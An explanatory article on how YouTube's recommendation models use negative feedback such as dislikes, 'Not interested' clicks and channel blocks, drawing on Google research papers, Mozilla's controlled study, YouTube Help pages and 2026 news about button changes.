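# How YouTube's recommendation system treats dislikes, "Not interested" and channel blocks

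## How YouTube chooses videos and what counts as negative feedback

YouTube fills much of its homepage, and the space beside every video, with recommendations that software picks for each viewer. These recommendations drive more viewing than channel subscriptions or search, according to YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Viewers can object by pressing the thumbs-down on a video, marking a recommendation "Not interested", saying that they have already watched it, or asking not to see recommendations from the channel. Does YouTube then show them less of what they rejected, the same amount, or more?

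Published tests of these buttons found effects ranging from barely noticeable to the near-disappearance of a topic from the homepage. Some of the variation comes from differences between the buttons, but much of it arises because the tests looked at different parts of the site and defined a reduction differently.

### From a viewing history to a screen

YouTube's software compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers, a method engineers call collaborative filtering. For example, someone who watches tennis highlights most evenings and has never played a jazz video may find a jazz concert on their homepage because people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. YouTube uses nearly the same example itself.

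*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by three Google engineers, describes the recommendation system as two neural networks working in sequence. YouTube splits the work because it has tens of milliseconds to choose from millions of videos, which is too little time to examine each one closely. This public account is detailed, but it is now ten years old.

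The first network retrieves candidate videos. It takes in Ruth's recent activity (up to 50 watched videos and 50 searches in the paper's experiments) and facts such as her age, region and device, and condenses them into a vector, a list of numbers that represents her tastes. Every video also has a vector. The network learns both kinds of vector from what people go on to watch, so that a viewer's vector ends up close to those of the videos they are likely to play next. The few hundred videos whose vectors are closest to Ruth's become the candidates. They include the trio concert because other tennis fans watched concerts.

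The second network ranks the remaining videos. Because there are only hundreds, it can use far more information about each one, such as how many videos Ruth has watched from that channel, when she last watched anything on the topic, and how often YouTube has already shown her the video. It scores each video and sorts the list by score. In 2016 the score was roughly the watch time YouTube could expect from showing the video once.

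Filters can remove further candidates after that. Google's online course on recommendation systems describes such a final stage, and a copy of its introduction, *Recommendations: What and Why?*, gives the example of removing items that the user explicitly disliked. The course is teaching material and doesn't show that YouTube's live system has such a filter. YouTube does say that, late in the process, it demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, even when clicks and watch time favour them.

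A later Google recommender, for short-form content, uses the same two stages, according to *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023). The paper adds that ranking models and simple rules applied after retrieval also handle negative feedback. A rejection can therefore act at several points, and its effect depends on which. If Ruth's dislike reaches only the ranking stage, retrieval will keep supplying jazz videos and ranking will have to keep pushing them down.

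The remaining videos appear on what engineers call a surface, such as the homepage, the "Up Next" suggestions on the watch page, or the Shorts feed of brief vertical videos. These surfaces use different information. YouTube's current Help page, *How YouTube recommendations work*, names watch history as the main signal for the homepage and the video now playing as the main signal for "Up Next". If a friend sends Ruth a jazz clip and she opens it, the suggestions beside it will probably include jazz, whatever she rejected the day before. A test of the homepage therefore cannot show what a button does on the watch page.

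### Skips, watch time and complaints

Explicit negative feedback is a deliberate act of rejection, such as a dislike, a "Not interested" click or a channel block. Implicit negative feedback is behaviour that engineers interpret as rejection, such as scrolling past a video or leaving it after a few seconds. Wang and colleagues used both kinds, dislikes and skips, to train their model. In the 2016 ranking network, every video shown but not clicked served as a negative example.

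Recommenders rely on implicit signals because they are much more plentiful than explicit ones. YouTube already had thumbs and surveys in 2016, but Covington and colleagues trained retrieval on completed watches, which were more plentiful by orders of magnitude. They did not train that network to predict a thumbs-down. More recent data also show that explicit feedback can be rare. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on reducing unwanted recommendations, covers about 7,600 users of a video service. About 60% of them reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and more than 95% reported at most one in 100. The paper attributes this partly to menus, since the options take several taps to reach, and notes that many people may just skip what they don't like.

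Skips are common but hard to interpret. Ruth may scroll past the trio concert because she can't stand jazz, or because it is late and the concert lasts two hours.

Positive signals have a similar problem, and YouTube has revised how it uses them more than once. According to YouTube, clicks were a poor guide because people click on a promising title and find that the video is about something else. The company added watch time in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. It later decided that watch time wasn't enough either, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later wish they had skipped. YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It trains a model to predict the answers of everyone who didn't see or fill in the survey.

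Clicks and watch time measure engagement, or what people do with a video, while survey answers and likes are meant to measure satisfaction, or whether people were glad they watched it. The two can easily differ. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts with the familiar case of someone who opens a video that looks appealing and watches for a while before realising it isn't what they wanted. Those minutes still count as watch time.

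A disliked video can have signals both for and against it. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, a 2022 study by the foundation behind the Firefox browser, noted that the dislike button existed only in the video player, whereas "Not interested" and the channel block were in a menu on the recommendation itself. Ruth therefore had to open the trio concert before she could dislike it, so YouTube would record a click and some watch time as well as the dislike. If she watched for twenty minutes first, those minutes would count in the concert's favour on any measure of engagement, while the dislike would count against it as a sign of dissatisfaction. The overall effect depends on how the models weigh the two. YouTube has published no fixed formula and says that the importance of each signal varies from viewer to viewer.

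The dislike button also records the same thing whether Ruth objects to the sound quality, the pianist or jazz in general. "Not interested" doesn't specify her reason either, but when she clicks it on the homepage, the click isn't accompanied by a view.

### Four meanings of "less"

Even if every signal were clear, people could disagree about what a rejection should achieve. Ruth might want only this concert to stop appearing, or she might want the whole channel gone. She might expect to see fewer similar videos, such as other piano trios, from any channel, or she might want no more jazz at all. These are all reasonable readings of "show me less of this", and a button can do one without doing the others.

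Whether blocking a channel works depends on whether the user wants to avoid that channel or its whole topic. In August 2022, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran simulated accounts, which are scripts that watch and click like a user. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, and then tried to get rid of that topic. Some accounts repeatedly chose "Don't recommend channel" on the homepage. Afterwards, the blocked channels made up only 0% to 2% of homepage recommendations, but 16% to 24% of recommendations were still on the topic, from channels that the account had not blocked. (Another table in the same paper implies a lower figure, about 10%, for one of the four topics.)

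When Gizmodo asked about Mozilla's findings, a YouTube spokesperson said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. This argument has some merit, since a tennis fan who rejects one rambling match analysis would still want to see other tennis videos. It is much weaker for a viewer who has rejected forty videos on the same subject and presumably wants no more of them.

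Researchers have mostly chosen standards in between. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a video the user had rejected. One participant rejected a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films and later got a list of the scariest opening scenes from the same channel. Another rejected live webcams from wartime Ukraine and got a video about the removal of dead Russian soldiers from a different channel. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the method, concedes that a single rejection need not suppress a whole topic. It still judges YouTube by similarity, arguing that viewers have no other tools for avoiding unwanted recommendations. Wang and colleagues used a narrower measure, the share of recommendations from the same creator or the same cluster of related content. Liu and colleagues measured topic share, the percentage of recommendations that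 belong to a given topic. A 40% reduction therefore means something different on each measure.

### Before and after

Ruth would learn very little about a button's effect by counting the jazz videos on her homepage before clicking it and again a few days later, because her recommendations would have changed even without the click.

Some of that change makes the button look more effective than it is. The ranking network that Covington and colleagues described demotes a video that a viewer was recently shown but did not watch, starting with the next page load, so the concert would tend to slip down the page even if Ruth did nothing. Mozilla found that recommendations resembling a rejected video became rarer over time, while the effect of the feedback itself stayed about the same. It suggested that this could be because the popular videos of the moment change, or because YouTube's estimate of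 a person's interest in a subject fades when they stop watching it. People also tend to complain when the feed is at its worst, so the next one will usually look better by chance.

A topic's share of the homepage can also drift upward. Liu and colleagues kept some accounts that watched the 40 videos and then only refreshed the homepage. Their topic share rose by 32% on average. With five such accounts per topic, the rise was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. But if a topic's share was going to rise anyway, a button that held it steady would look useless in a simple count, even though it had done some good.

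Ruth needs to know what her homepage would have looked like had she not clicked. She can't observe that, but a researcher can estimate it across many people with a control group. Mozilla built a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube and assigned volunteers to groups at random. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a different signal such as a channel block, or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla compares this to the placebo in a medical trial. It matters that people in the control group pressed the button too, because viewers who reject a video probably differ from viewers who don't, both in what YouTube was showing them and in what they do next.

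In the trial, about 0.1% of recommendations after a channel block came from the rejected channel, compared with about 0.4% in the control group. Blocking cut such recommendations by roughly three quarters, but they were rare to begin with. If the control rate applied evenly to everyone, a person who sent no feedback would still have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing from the channel in their next 100 recommendations. Many people who blocked a channel and never saw it again would therefore have had the same experience if the button had done nothing.

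Random assignment balances the groups only on average, and volunteers go on watching whatever they like after they click. Simulated accounts remove that source of variation, but they don't behave like real people. Google's engineers can also run the recommender itself. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary usage logs cannot isolate the effect of a dislike, because it is mixed with other signals from the same viewer. They gave simulated users identical histories up to the last video, added a dislike in one version and left it out in the other, and compared the recommendations that followed. They call the difference responsiveness, meaning how much the recommender cuts similar videos because of the negative signal.

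## What YouTube says each button does

YouTube says on its Help pages and in a few blog posts that its feedback controls affect later recommendations, but it doesn't say by how much. Its descriptions vary from button to button, and sometimes from page to page for the same button.

The table lists the main controls, based on the instructions in YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* and related Help pages from 2026.

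| Control | Where it is | YouTube's description | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Video player, except on Shorts | Helps "inform what to avoid recommending" | The instructions for clearing feedback don't mention it |
| "Not interested" | Menu beside a recommendation | Helps "inform what to avoid recommending"; "may be used to tune" recommendations | Delete all such feedback in My Activity |
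| "I've already watched the video" or "I don't like the video" | "Tell us why", after clicking "Not interested" | Lets viewers "further customize" recommendations | No separate procedure |
| "Don't recommend channel" | Menu beside a recommendation | A signal that the viewer probably didn't enjoy the channel; "may be used to tune" recommendations | Same deletion as for "Not interested" |
| Deleting a watched video | YouTube History | "May reduce the chance of similar recommendations" | YouTube describes no way to restore the entry |

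### Dislikes and "Not interested"

YouTube describes the dislike and "Not interested" buttons in almost the same words. On its general Help page, it says that videos a viewer dislikes and videos they mark "Not interested" both inform what it should avoid recommending in future. It doesn't specify whether that means the video, its channel or the whole topic. "Inform" is also a weak commitment, since a signal can inform a decision and still be outweighed by others, such as watch time.

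On its step-by-step page, YouTube presents dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and channel blocks as ways to influence recommendations and search results, but it gives no example of any of them changing a search. Further down, it says more cautiously that "Not interested" clicks and channel blocks "may be used" to tune recommendations. It doesn't use that phrase for dislikes, but the difference could easily be accidental.

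In March 2026 a YouTube community manager posted an FAQ covering the controls together. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found several gaps in it. YouTube didn't say whether one "Not interested" click makes a measurable difference or whether viewers have to repeat it across many videos. It also didn't say how long a channel block lasts, or how a click on the homepage affects the Shorts feed or "Up Next".

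Ruth can click "Not interested" on the homepage and beside a video she is watching, but she can't tell from this where YouTube applies the feedback. A click on the homepage might affect only the homepage.

### "I've already watched the video"

After clicking "Not interested" on a video, a viewer can select "Tell us why" and choose between "I've already watched the video" and "I don't like the video". On televisions and games consoles the list also includes "Don't recommend channel".

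The first two reasons can mean nearly opposite things. Suppose Ruth watches a tennis final, loves it, and clicks "Not interested" when she sees it on her homepage again the next day. She has had enough of that match but doesn't dislike it. Researchers call this satiation. Ideally YouTube would stop recommending the match but keep recommending tennis. If it treated her click as a dislike, she would get fewer of the videos she enjoys most.

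YouTube has published little about how it uses the reasons viewers can give for choosing "Not interested". It says that giving a reason lets viewers customise their recommendations further, and according to PPC Land, the FAQ confirms that YouTube adjusts recommendations after either answer. But YouTube doesn't describe what either answer changes. For example, it doesn't say whether "already watched" removes only that video, whether the video can come back later, or whether the answer affects similar videos. Its list of main signals includes "Not interested" but neither of the two reasons.

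The order of the clicks adds to the uncertainty. Ruth has to press "Not interested", which YouTube says it uses to learn what to avoid, before she can explain that she has already seen the match. Her explanation would then have to cancel or weaken that signal. If she skips the optional question, her click looks the same as one from somebody who hates tennis. YouTube could guess her reason from her watch history, but it doesn't say that it does. Any count of "Not interested" clicks therefore probably includes some from people who don't dislike the subject.

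### Blocking a channel

YouTube made its firmest promise when it launched the channel block in 2019. In *Giving you more control over your Homepage and Up Next videos*, El-Dardiry, a senior product manager at YouTube, told viewers that they "should no longer see videos from that channel" among their suggestions. El-Dardiry added that viewers might still find the channel's videos by subscribing, searching, visiting the channel's page or opening the Trending tab. From the start, the block therefore applied only to recommendations, and even if it worked perfectly, it would not hide a channel everywhere.

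YouTube's later descriptions are inconsistent. In March 2026, YouTube still told viewers on its British-English Help page, *Manage your recommendations and search results*, that they could "make sure" a channel's videos didn't appear in their recommendations. A few lines down, it said the same feedback "may be used" to tune recommendations. The American-English page from April 2026 has the second phrase but not the first. On its general Help page, YouTube calls a block a signal that the viewer probably didn't enjoy the channel's content. YouTube may have softened its promise, or it may not have updated the two editions at the same time.

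If YouTube applied the block as a rule, it would remove the channel's videos every time, however much Ruth seemed to like them. A signal would only lower the videos' scores, so a strong enough sign of interest could bring them back. Liu and colleagues still found a few videos from blocked channels on the homepage, which could be explained by either a rule that sometimes fails or a very strong signal.

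YouTube promises nothing about similar channels in any of these descriptions. The Mozilla Foundation suggested that YouTube explain on the button itself that blocking a channel reliably reduces recommendations from it, but that videos from similar channels might still appear.

### Deleting history and clearing feedback

Deleting a video from watch history removes evidence that the viewer was interested, whereas the buttons add evidence that they weren't. Deletion suits a case like Ruth's, where she opens a jazz clip from a friend and then finds jazz on her homepage. YouTube advises viewers who get unwanted recommendations on a topic to delete a video they watched about it or a search they made for it. This is the closest YouTube comes to offering a remedy for a whole topic, and it says only that deletion may make similar recommendations less likely.

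Viewers can delete a single video from their watch history by pressing the X beside it in "Manage YouTube History", according to Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps*. They can't use this method against a channel they have never watched. YouTube doesn't explain what happens to a dislike when the viewer deletes that video from their history, so Ruth might remove a misleading sign of interest and keep her dislike, or she might lose both.

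YouTube is much more definite about what happens when viewers turn off their history. If they have no significant earlier history, the homepage keeps its search bar and menu but stops recommending videos, so they lose the recommendations they want along with the ones they don't.

Turning off history has also become a legal issue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a user's personal data. EDRi, a digital rights network, submitted its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) about this duty to Belgium's telecoms regulator in March. When EDRi examined YouTube's website and apps in February 2026, it found that users could get such a recommender only by switching off YouTube History and losing their record of past viewing, and that the account setup screens never mentioned this option. The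 complaint is one side of a dispute, but its description of the link between history and recommendations matches YouTube's own.

Viewers who want to undo a "Not interested" click or a channel block have to go to My Activity, the page where Google records what people do on its services. There they open "Other Google activity", find the entry for YouTube "Not interested" feedback and select "Delete". The entry also covers channel blocks, and YouTube says the procedure clears all such feedback, so someone who used it to unblock one channel would also withdraw every other block and every "Not interested" click. Television viewers have to do this on a phone or computer.

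YouTube lets viewers delete their feedback if they don't want it to influence their recommendations. This suggests that old feedback can keep affecting recommendations until the viewer deletes it, though not necessarily as much as recent feedback does.

### How the buttons have changed

Until November 2021, everyone could see how many people had disliked a video, and some viewers used the count to decide whether to watch. YouTube then hid it from everyone but the creator. The company said this was to reduce harassment, because in an experiment people were less likely to gang up on a video to drive up its dislikes when they couldn't see the count. It kept the button so that viewers could "tune their recommendations" and give creators private feedback. With the count gone, viewers had less reason to press the button as a warning or a protest, which may have made dislikes a better guide to personal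 taste, but YouTube has not published data on this.

In one test on Shorts, YouTube moved the dislike button into the three-dot menu to make room for a "Save" button, as Social Media Today reported. In December 2025 it tried merging the dislike with "Not interested", according to Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025). Some people in the test saw the label "Dislike" and others saw "Not interested", but both options did the same thing and led to an optional survey about the reason. YouTube said that many viewers already used the two options interchangeably or weren't sure how they differed. Gutelle reported in *YouTube hid the dislike button. Now it's considering a name change* that the company wanted to check whether this was true.

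YouTube removed the Shorts dislike button a few months later, as *YouTube Shorts nixes 'dislikes' and lets you double the playback speed* (Dent, 2026) reported on 26 June. In its announcement, YouTube said it would rely on "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel", which it called more precise. It had learned from viewers that a dislike could mean anything from poor audio to "not my cup of tea". YouTube also replaced the thumbs-up with a heart and said the changes would roll out over time.

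The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If viewers use "Dislike" and "Not interested" interchangeably, then a "Not interested" click is just as vague as a dislike. A viewer who can't stand the sound on a Short and no longer has a thumbs-down button may well press "Not interested" instead. Any extra precision would have to come from the follow-up question, which viewers can skip. A channel block is more specific, but it doesn't help a viewer who dislikes one Short and enjoys the rest of the channel.

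Ordinary videos still have the dislike button. In October 2026 some users noticed that it had moved into the three-dot menu. In *YouTube's war on the Dislike button appears to be far from over*, Oberoi (2026) took this for a test that might end the way the one on Shorts had. Schoon (2026) reported in *YouTube says it's not hiding the dislike button* that YouTube denied this two days later in a statement to the technology site 9to5Google. The new layout applied only to creators looking at their own uploads, and Schenck (2026) pointed out in *Put down your pitchforks* that creators have little reason to dislike those.

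All the buttons that researchers tested between 2021 and 2023 still exist for ordinary videos, though YouTube may have changed how it uses them. Any result about dislikes on Shorts concerns a button that YouTube has withdrawn.

### A feed made from a prompt

None of these controls lets Ruth ask YouTube not to recommend jazz. YouTube does have an option called "Not", followed by the name of a topic, but it doesn't exclude the topic. A viewer who has filtered the homepage by a topic can use it to report that a video doesn't belong there.

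In November 2025 YouTube began testing a newer feature, "Your custom feed", in which viewers type a description of what they want to watch. Social Media Today reported at the time that, according to YouTube, a prompt would update the viewer's existing homepage recommendations. Android Authority's *YouTube is testing a custom feed* (2025) described the feature as a way to ask for more or less of something, but the YouTube statement that Social Media Today quoted doesn't mention asking for less.

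The version that YouTube launched on 27 May 2026 instead uses the prompt to create a second feed alongside the normal homepage, and viewers can switch between the two, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*. YouTube offered it only in the United States, to signed-in viewers who used YouTube in English and had both watch and search history turned on. YouTube's sample prompts include a request for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work and a request for something different from the usual feed. The second is the closest that the examples come to rejecting anything.

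Ruth could presumably type "live music, but no jazz", since the box takes free text. But YouTube's Help page for the feature doesn't mention requests for less of something or say that the feed will respect an exclusion. Even if the custom feed left out jazz, her normal homepage could still show it. YouTube describes only an indirect effect on the homepage, in which videos she watches in the custom feed enter her watch history and may then influence her main recommendations. Jazz might appear less often as YouTube learns what she likes, but YouTube doesn't say that the prompt itself counts against jazz outside the custom feed.

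YouTube at first allowed each viewer only one custom feed, but Social Media Today reported in September 2026 that viewers could have up to eight. Custom feeds will replace the topic filters at the top of the mobile app's homepage. Prompts still expire after a few weeks without use, so a custom feed is also a poor way to record a permanent objection.

### What Google tells regulators

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to list, in plain language, the main factors in their recommender systems and any options users have for influencing them. A platform can do this by naming "Not interested" as a signal, without reporting whether clicking it changes anything. EY audited Google's compliance. In its response to the audit, Google (2025) lists only one comment under this rule, about Google Maps, so EY apparently had no complaint about YouTube's description.

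Platforms must also assess the risks their services create. The assessment Google (2025) prepared for the European Commission includes the risk that limited transparency or options could impair people's ability to make informed decisions about what they view. Its YouTube chapter covers turning off watch history and deleting activity but doesn't mention dislikes, "Not interested" or channel blocks.

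The same chapter shows that YouTube can measure outcomes. Reviewers check a sample of videos to estimate what share of all views goes to videos that break YouTube's rules, and the company publishes the result every quarter. The figure is about 0.1%. YouTube could report a similar number for rejected content, such as the share of recommendations that come from channels the viewer has blocked, but the assessment does not include one. *Measuring Risk II* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, criticizes the assessment more broadly for not turning what YouTube can measure into findings that regulators or the public can use.

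Without such figures, YouTube's documents are evidence of what each button is for, and they give researchers claims to test. If a blocked channel kept appearing on the homepage, that would contradict the 2019 announcement, but more jazz from other channels would not, because YouTube never promised to remove the topic. The documents don't show how large any effect is. A control that "may reduce the chance" of similar recommendations could remove half of them or one in a thousand.

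## How YouTube's published ranking models use dislikes and dismissals

Google's engineers have described several of YouTube's recommendation models in research papers. The papers explain what each model learns from, so a reader can work out where a dislike could enter and what effect it would have. They don't report what happens after one viewer presses one button.

A model can use a dislike as a training label, which is an outcome it learns to predict or avoid, or as an input feature, which is information about the viewer or video that it uses to make a prediction. If YouTube uses dislikes only as labels, the model learns from everyone's dislikes, including Ruth's dislike of the trio concert, what kind of viewer dislikes what kind of video. It would learn nearly the same thing without hers, so her own recommendations would hardly change. If her dislike is also an input feature, the model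 can use it the next time it scores a video for her.

### Watch time in 2016

Neither of the two networks that Covington and colleagues described in 2016 learned to predict dislikes. Their retrieval network turned the closeness of the viewer's vector to each video's vector into a probability that the viewer would watch that video next:

P(video i) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

Here u is the viewer's vector, vᵢ is the vector of video i, and the sum runs over all videos. The dot product vᵢ · u is large when the two vectors point the same way.

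The engineers trained the network with completed watches as positive examples. For negative examples, they sampled several thousand videos from the catalogue, whether or not anyone had rejected them. If Ruth watched the trio concert to the end and then disliked it, it would still count as a positive example. The network also summarised her viewing by averaging the vectors of the videos she had watched recently, so the concert would move that average towards jazz as much as if she had loved it. The engineers listed no dislikes among the network's other inputs.

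The ranking network estimated watch time by learning the odds of a click, with each click weighted by how long the person then watched. Suppose YouTube shows a video 100 times, and five people click and watch for ten minutes each. Measured in minutes, the clicks have a total weight of 50. The 95 showings without a click have a weight of one each, so the network learns odds of 50 to 95, or about 0.53. That is close to the actual average of half a minute of watching per showing.

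This method gives some protection against misleading titles, because someone who leaves after ten seconds adds almost nothing to the score. But it doesn't protect against a video that people watch for ten minutes and then dislike. If all five viewers in the example had disliked the video, the odds would still be 0.53.

Past dislikes could still have been an input feature, because the ranking network used hundreds of features and the engineers described only some of them. They said the most important features captured the viewer's past interactions with the same video and similar ones.

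### Predicting dismissals on the watch page

By 2019 Google had a ranking model that did learn from rejection. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) describes how the model ordered the suggestions on YouTube's watch page. Several retrieval methods together first supplied a few hundred candidates. One matched the topic of the current video, and another found videos that people often watched with it.

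For each candidate, the model predicted several things the viewer might do. Zhao and colleagues sort these into engagement, such as clicking and watching, and satisfaction, such as liking, rating or dismissing a video. The model predicted probabilities for some actions, such as clicks and likes, and numerical values for others, such as time spent or the rating the viewer would give.

Zhao and colleagues name only one kind of explicit negative feedback, dismissals, which are clicks that remove a recommendation from view. They write of "satisfaction behaviors, such as likes and dismissals" and never mention dislikes. The model may not have predicted dislikes, or they may have been left out because the phrase only gives examples.

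The paper also describes using dismissals only as a training label. It gives examples of the model's inputs, such as the video's content and description, the viewer's demographics, and the device, time and location. A viewer's own past dismissals may also have been inputs, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Without them, the model could keep predicting that a viewer wouldn't dismiss a jazz concert even after she had dismissed ten. It could also predict that she would dismiss one when she had never dismissed anything, because similar viewers had.

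Predicting clicks and dismissals with one network is awkward because the two may have little in common. The usual design passes everything through the same shared layers, and Zhao and colleagues note that this can harm the predictions when the tasks are only weakly related. They instead used a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks that all the tasks share in different proportions. Each task has its own gate, which decides how much to take from each expert:

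f(x) = g₁(x)f₁(x) + g₂(x)f₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)fₙ(x)

Here x is the information about the viewer and the video, each fᵢ is an expert, and the gate's values gᵢ add up to one. For example, the gate for dismissals might give 70% of the weight to one expert and 30% to the others, while the gate for clicks might spread its weight more evenly. The engineers found that the satisfaction tasks in the trained model tended to rely heavily on a few experts.

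In live tests on YouTube, a model with eight experts raised the engagement measure by 0.45% and the satisfaction measure, which came from survey ratings, by 3.07% compared with a small shared network. A larger shared network that needed as much computation as the eight experts raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. Zhao and colleagues say they also looked at the rate of dismissals in such tests, but they don't publish how it changed.

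The engineers also made a change that affects implicit negative feedback. People click videos near the top of a list partly because they are near the top. If Ruth ignores a concert in ninth place, she may not have got that far. Without a correction, a model will tend to learn that people don't want whatever it already placed low. The engineers added a small side network that estimated how much a video's position contributed to a click, and left the position out when scoring new recommendations. Engagement rose by 0.24%.

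### Turning the predictions into one score

The system combines its predictions into a single score to sort the list. Zhao and colleagues did this by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers set by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. They don't publish the weights or the exact formula.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the model predicts a watch value of 0.40 and a dislike probability of 0.10 for video A, and 0.35 and 0.01 for video B. For simplicity, each video's score is its watch value plus a weight times its dislike probability.

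| Weight on dislikes | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.36 | A |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | A |
| −1 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34 | B |

All three rows use the same predictions, so the model predicts dislikes equally well in each. Only the weight determines whether the dislike predictions help A, have no effect or put B first.

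A negative weight may also fail to change the order. At −0.5, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.345, so A still comes first even though it is ten times as likely to annoy Ruth. The order changes only when the weight is below about −0.56.

The weight also has to allow for how rare dislikes are. A real model would probably predict dislike probabilities much smaller than 0.10. If both dislike probabilities in the example were a hundred times smaller, the weight would have to be about −56 for B to come first. If dislikes and watch time had weights of similar size, the system would almost ignore dislikes.

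Multiplying the values leaves the same problem. One simple version multiplies the watch value by the chance that the viewer won't dislike the video. A scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and B scores 0.35 × 0.99 = 0.347, so A ranks higher. If the engineers square the second factor to give it more weight, A drops to 0.324 and B only to 0.343, so B ranks higher.

In a score like the one in the table, a predicted dislike can directly help a video only if its weight is positive. The popular claim that all engagement helps a video would require such a weight, but Google's engineers had no obvious reason to choose one. They classed dismissals with satisfaction, used the dismissal rate to measure satisfaction, and tuned the weights partly to improve it. This reasoning is an inference about dismissals on the watch page in 2019, and YouTube has not published even the sign of the weight it gives to dislikes.

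YouTube can also change the weights without retraining the model, because it applies them after the model makes its predictions. Zhao and colleagues count this as an advantage of having several predictions, which give them more "knobs to tune". Two outside tests of the same button, run a few months apart, may therefore have measured the system under different weights.

### Rewarding satisfaction at the retrieval stage

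In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google tried to bring satisfaction into retrieval, where the 2016 model had used only watches. They tested their method on a large commercial platform that they don't name. It is probably YouTube, since its survey has the same five-point scale and cut-off as "valued watchtime".

REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning method. The recommender chooses items, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. If the reward depends only on engagement, the recommender learns to choose whatever people engage with. The researchers found that this could go wrong because, in more than two million interactions with survey answers, people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it quite differently.

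Survey answers were too rare to use directly. Only about 2% of people who saw a survey answered it, and about one in thousands of interactions came with an answer. The researchers therefore trained a second network on the available answers to predict whether a person would have been satisfied with each item they consumed. The network's inputs were the person's history, the item, its creator and the time the person had spent on the item.

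The researchers trained this network on surveys alone. They thought surveys represented users better than likes and dismissals, because most people never press those buttons, but they say the same technique would work for dislikes and dismissals. Surveys are also biased. Most answers were favourable, perhaps because people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed. To keep the network from always predicting a favourable answer, the researchers gave unfavourable answers extra weight, and three or five times the normal weight worked best.

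*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), the later version of the paper, reports that multiplying the engagement reward by the predicted probability of satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter rule, which set the reward to zero if the probability was 0.75 or lower, worked better.

Suppose the engagement reward is the number of minutes watched, and Ruth watches the trio concert for 20 minutes and a tennis clip for five. On engagement alone, the concert's reward is four times the clip's. If the network estimates a 60% chance that she was satisfied with the concert and a 90% chance that she was satisfied with the clip, the concert's reward falls to zero and the clip's falls to 4.5.

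The reward in this example can't go below zero, however bad the concert was. The recommender would stop learning to suggest the concert, but it would get no penalty for having suggested it. The concert would become less likely to be recommended only because other choices received higher rewards.

In a live experiment that ran for more than a month, the new retrieval model reduced dislikes by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03% compared with a model that used only engagement. Likes rose by 0.53%, and one- and two-star survey answers fell by 1.89%. The satisfaction network had used neither dislikes nor dismissals, as inputs or as labels. A fall in dislikes therefore doesn't show that the system learns from them, or that disliking a video affects a user's recommendations.

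### Recommendations from a language model

YouTube now also uses a language model for retrieval. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini that generates recommendations much as a chatbot generates a sentence. When the paper was written, the model was supplying long videos and Shorts on several of YouTube's main surfaces.

Language models work with tokens, which are usually pieces of words, so the engineers had to turn videos into tokens too. They gave each video a "Semantic ID", a short series of codes based on its content and on which videos people watch together. The codes run from general to specific, so two videos of piano trios might share the first few and differ in the last. The engineers trained Gemini further on viewing histories and video information, such as titles, captions and topics. Finally, they trained it to take a viewer's history and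 produce the Semantic ID of a video the viewer had clicked.

He and colleagues give a sample format in which each entry in the viewer's history includes the channel, how long the viewer watched, what fraction of the video that was, and how long ago they watched it. If Ruth left a concert after 5% of its length, the model would receive that number as an input feature, a form of implicit negative feedback, and could learn what it usually means. The format has no field for a dislike, a dismissal or a channel block.

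Explicit feedback may enter through the training examples instead. The formula for the final training stage is, in simplified form:

loss = −r × Σ log P(next code | viewer's context and history, earlier codes)

Training reduces the loss by raising the probability the model gives to the codes of the clicked video. He and colleagues call r a "handcrafted reward signal" for the click. In practice, they used it to choose which clicks to train on, then weighted those clicks equally. For one set of experiments, they say they selected examples using "engagement and satisfaction signals", but they don't list these signals, so dislikes and dismissals may or may not be among them.

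Even if they are, their role would be limited. Suppose YouTube gives a click a reward of zero when the viewer then dislikes the video. Ruth's click on the concert would drop out of the training data, so the model wouldn't learn from it that people like her want jazz. But the model wouldn't learn to avoid the concert either, because this formula treats every example as a video to recommend. Google has tested, in a different model, a "not-to-recommend" loss that does teach avoidance.

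Because similar videos share codes, a language model that received Ruth's dislike of one piano trio could in principle apply it to others from channels she had never seen. He and colleagues don't test this. They report that adding PLUM's candidates raised a satisfaction measure by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, compared with adding the same number of candidates from the older model, but they give no figures for dislikes or dismissals.

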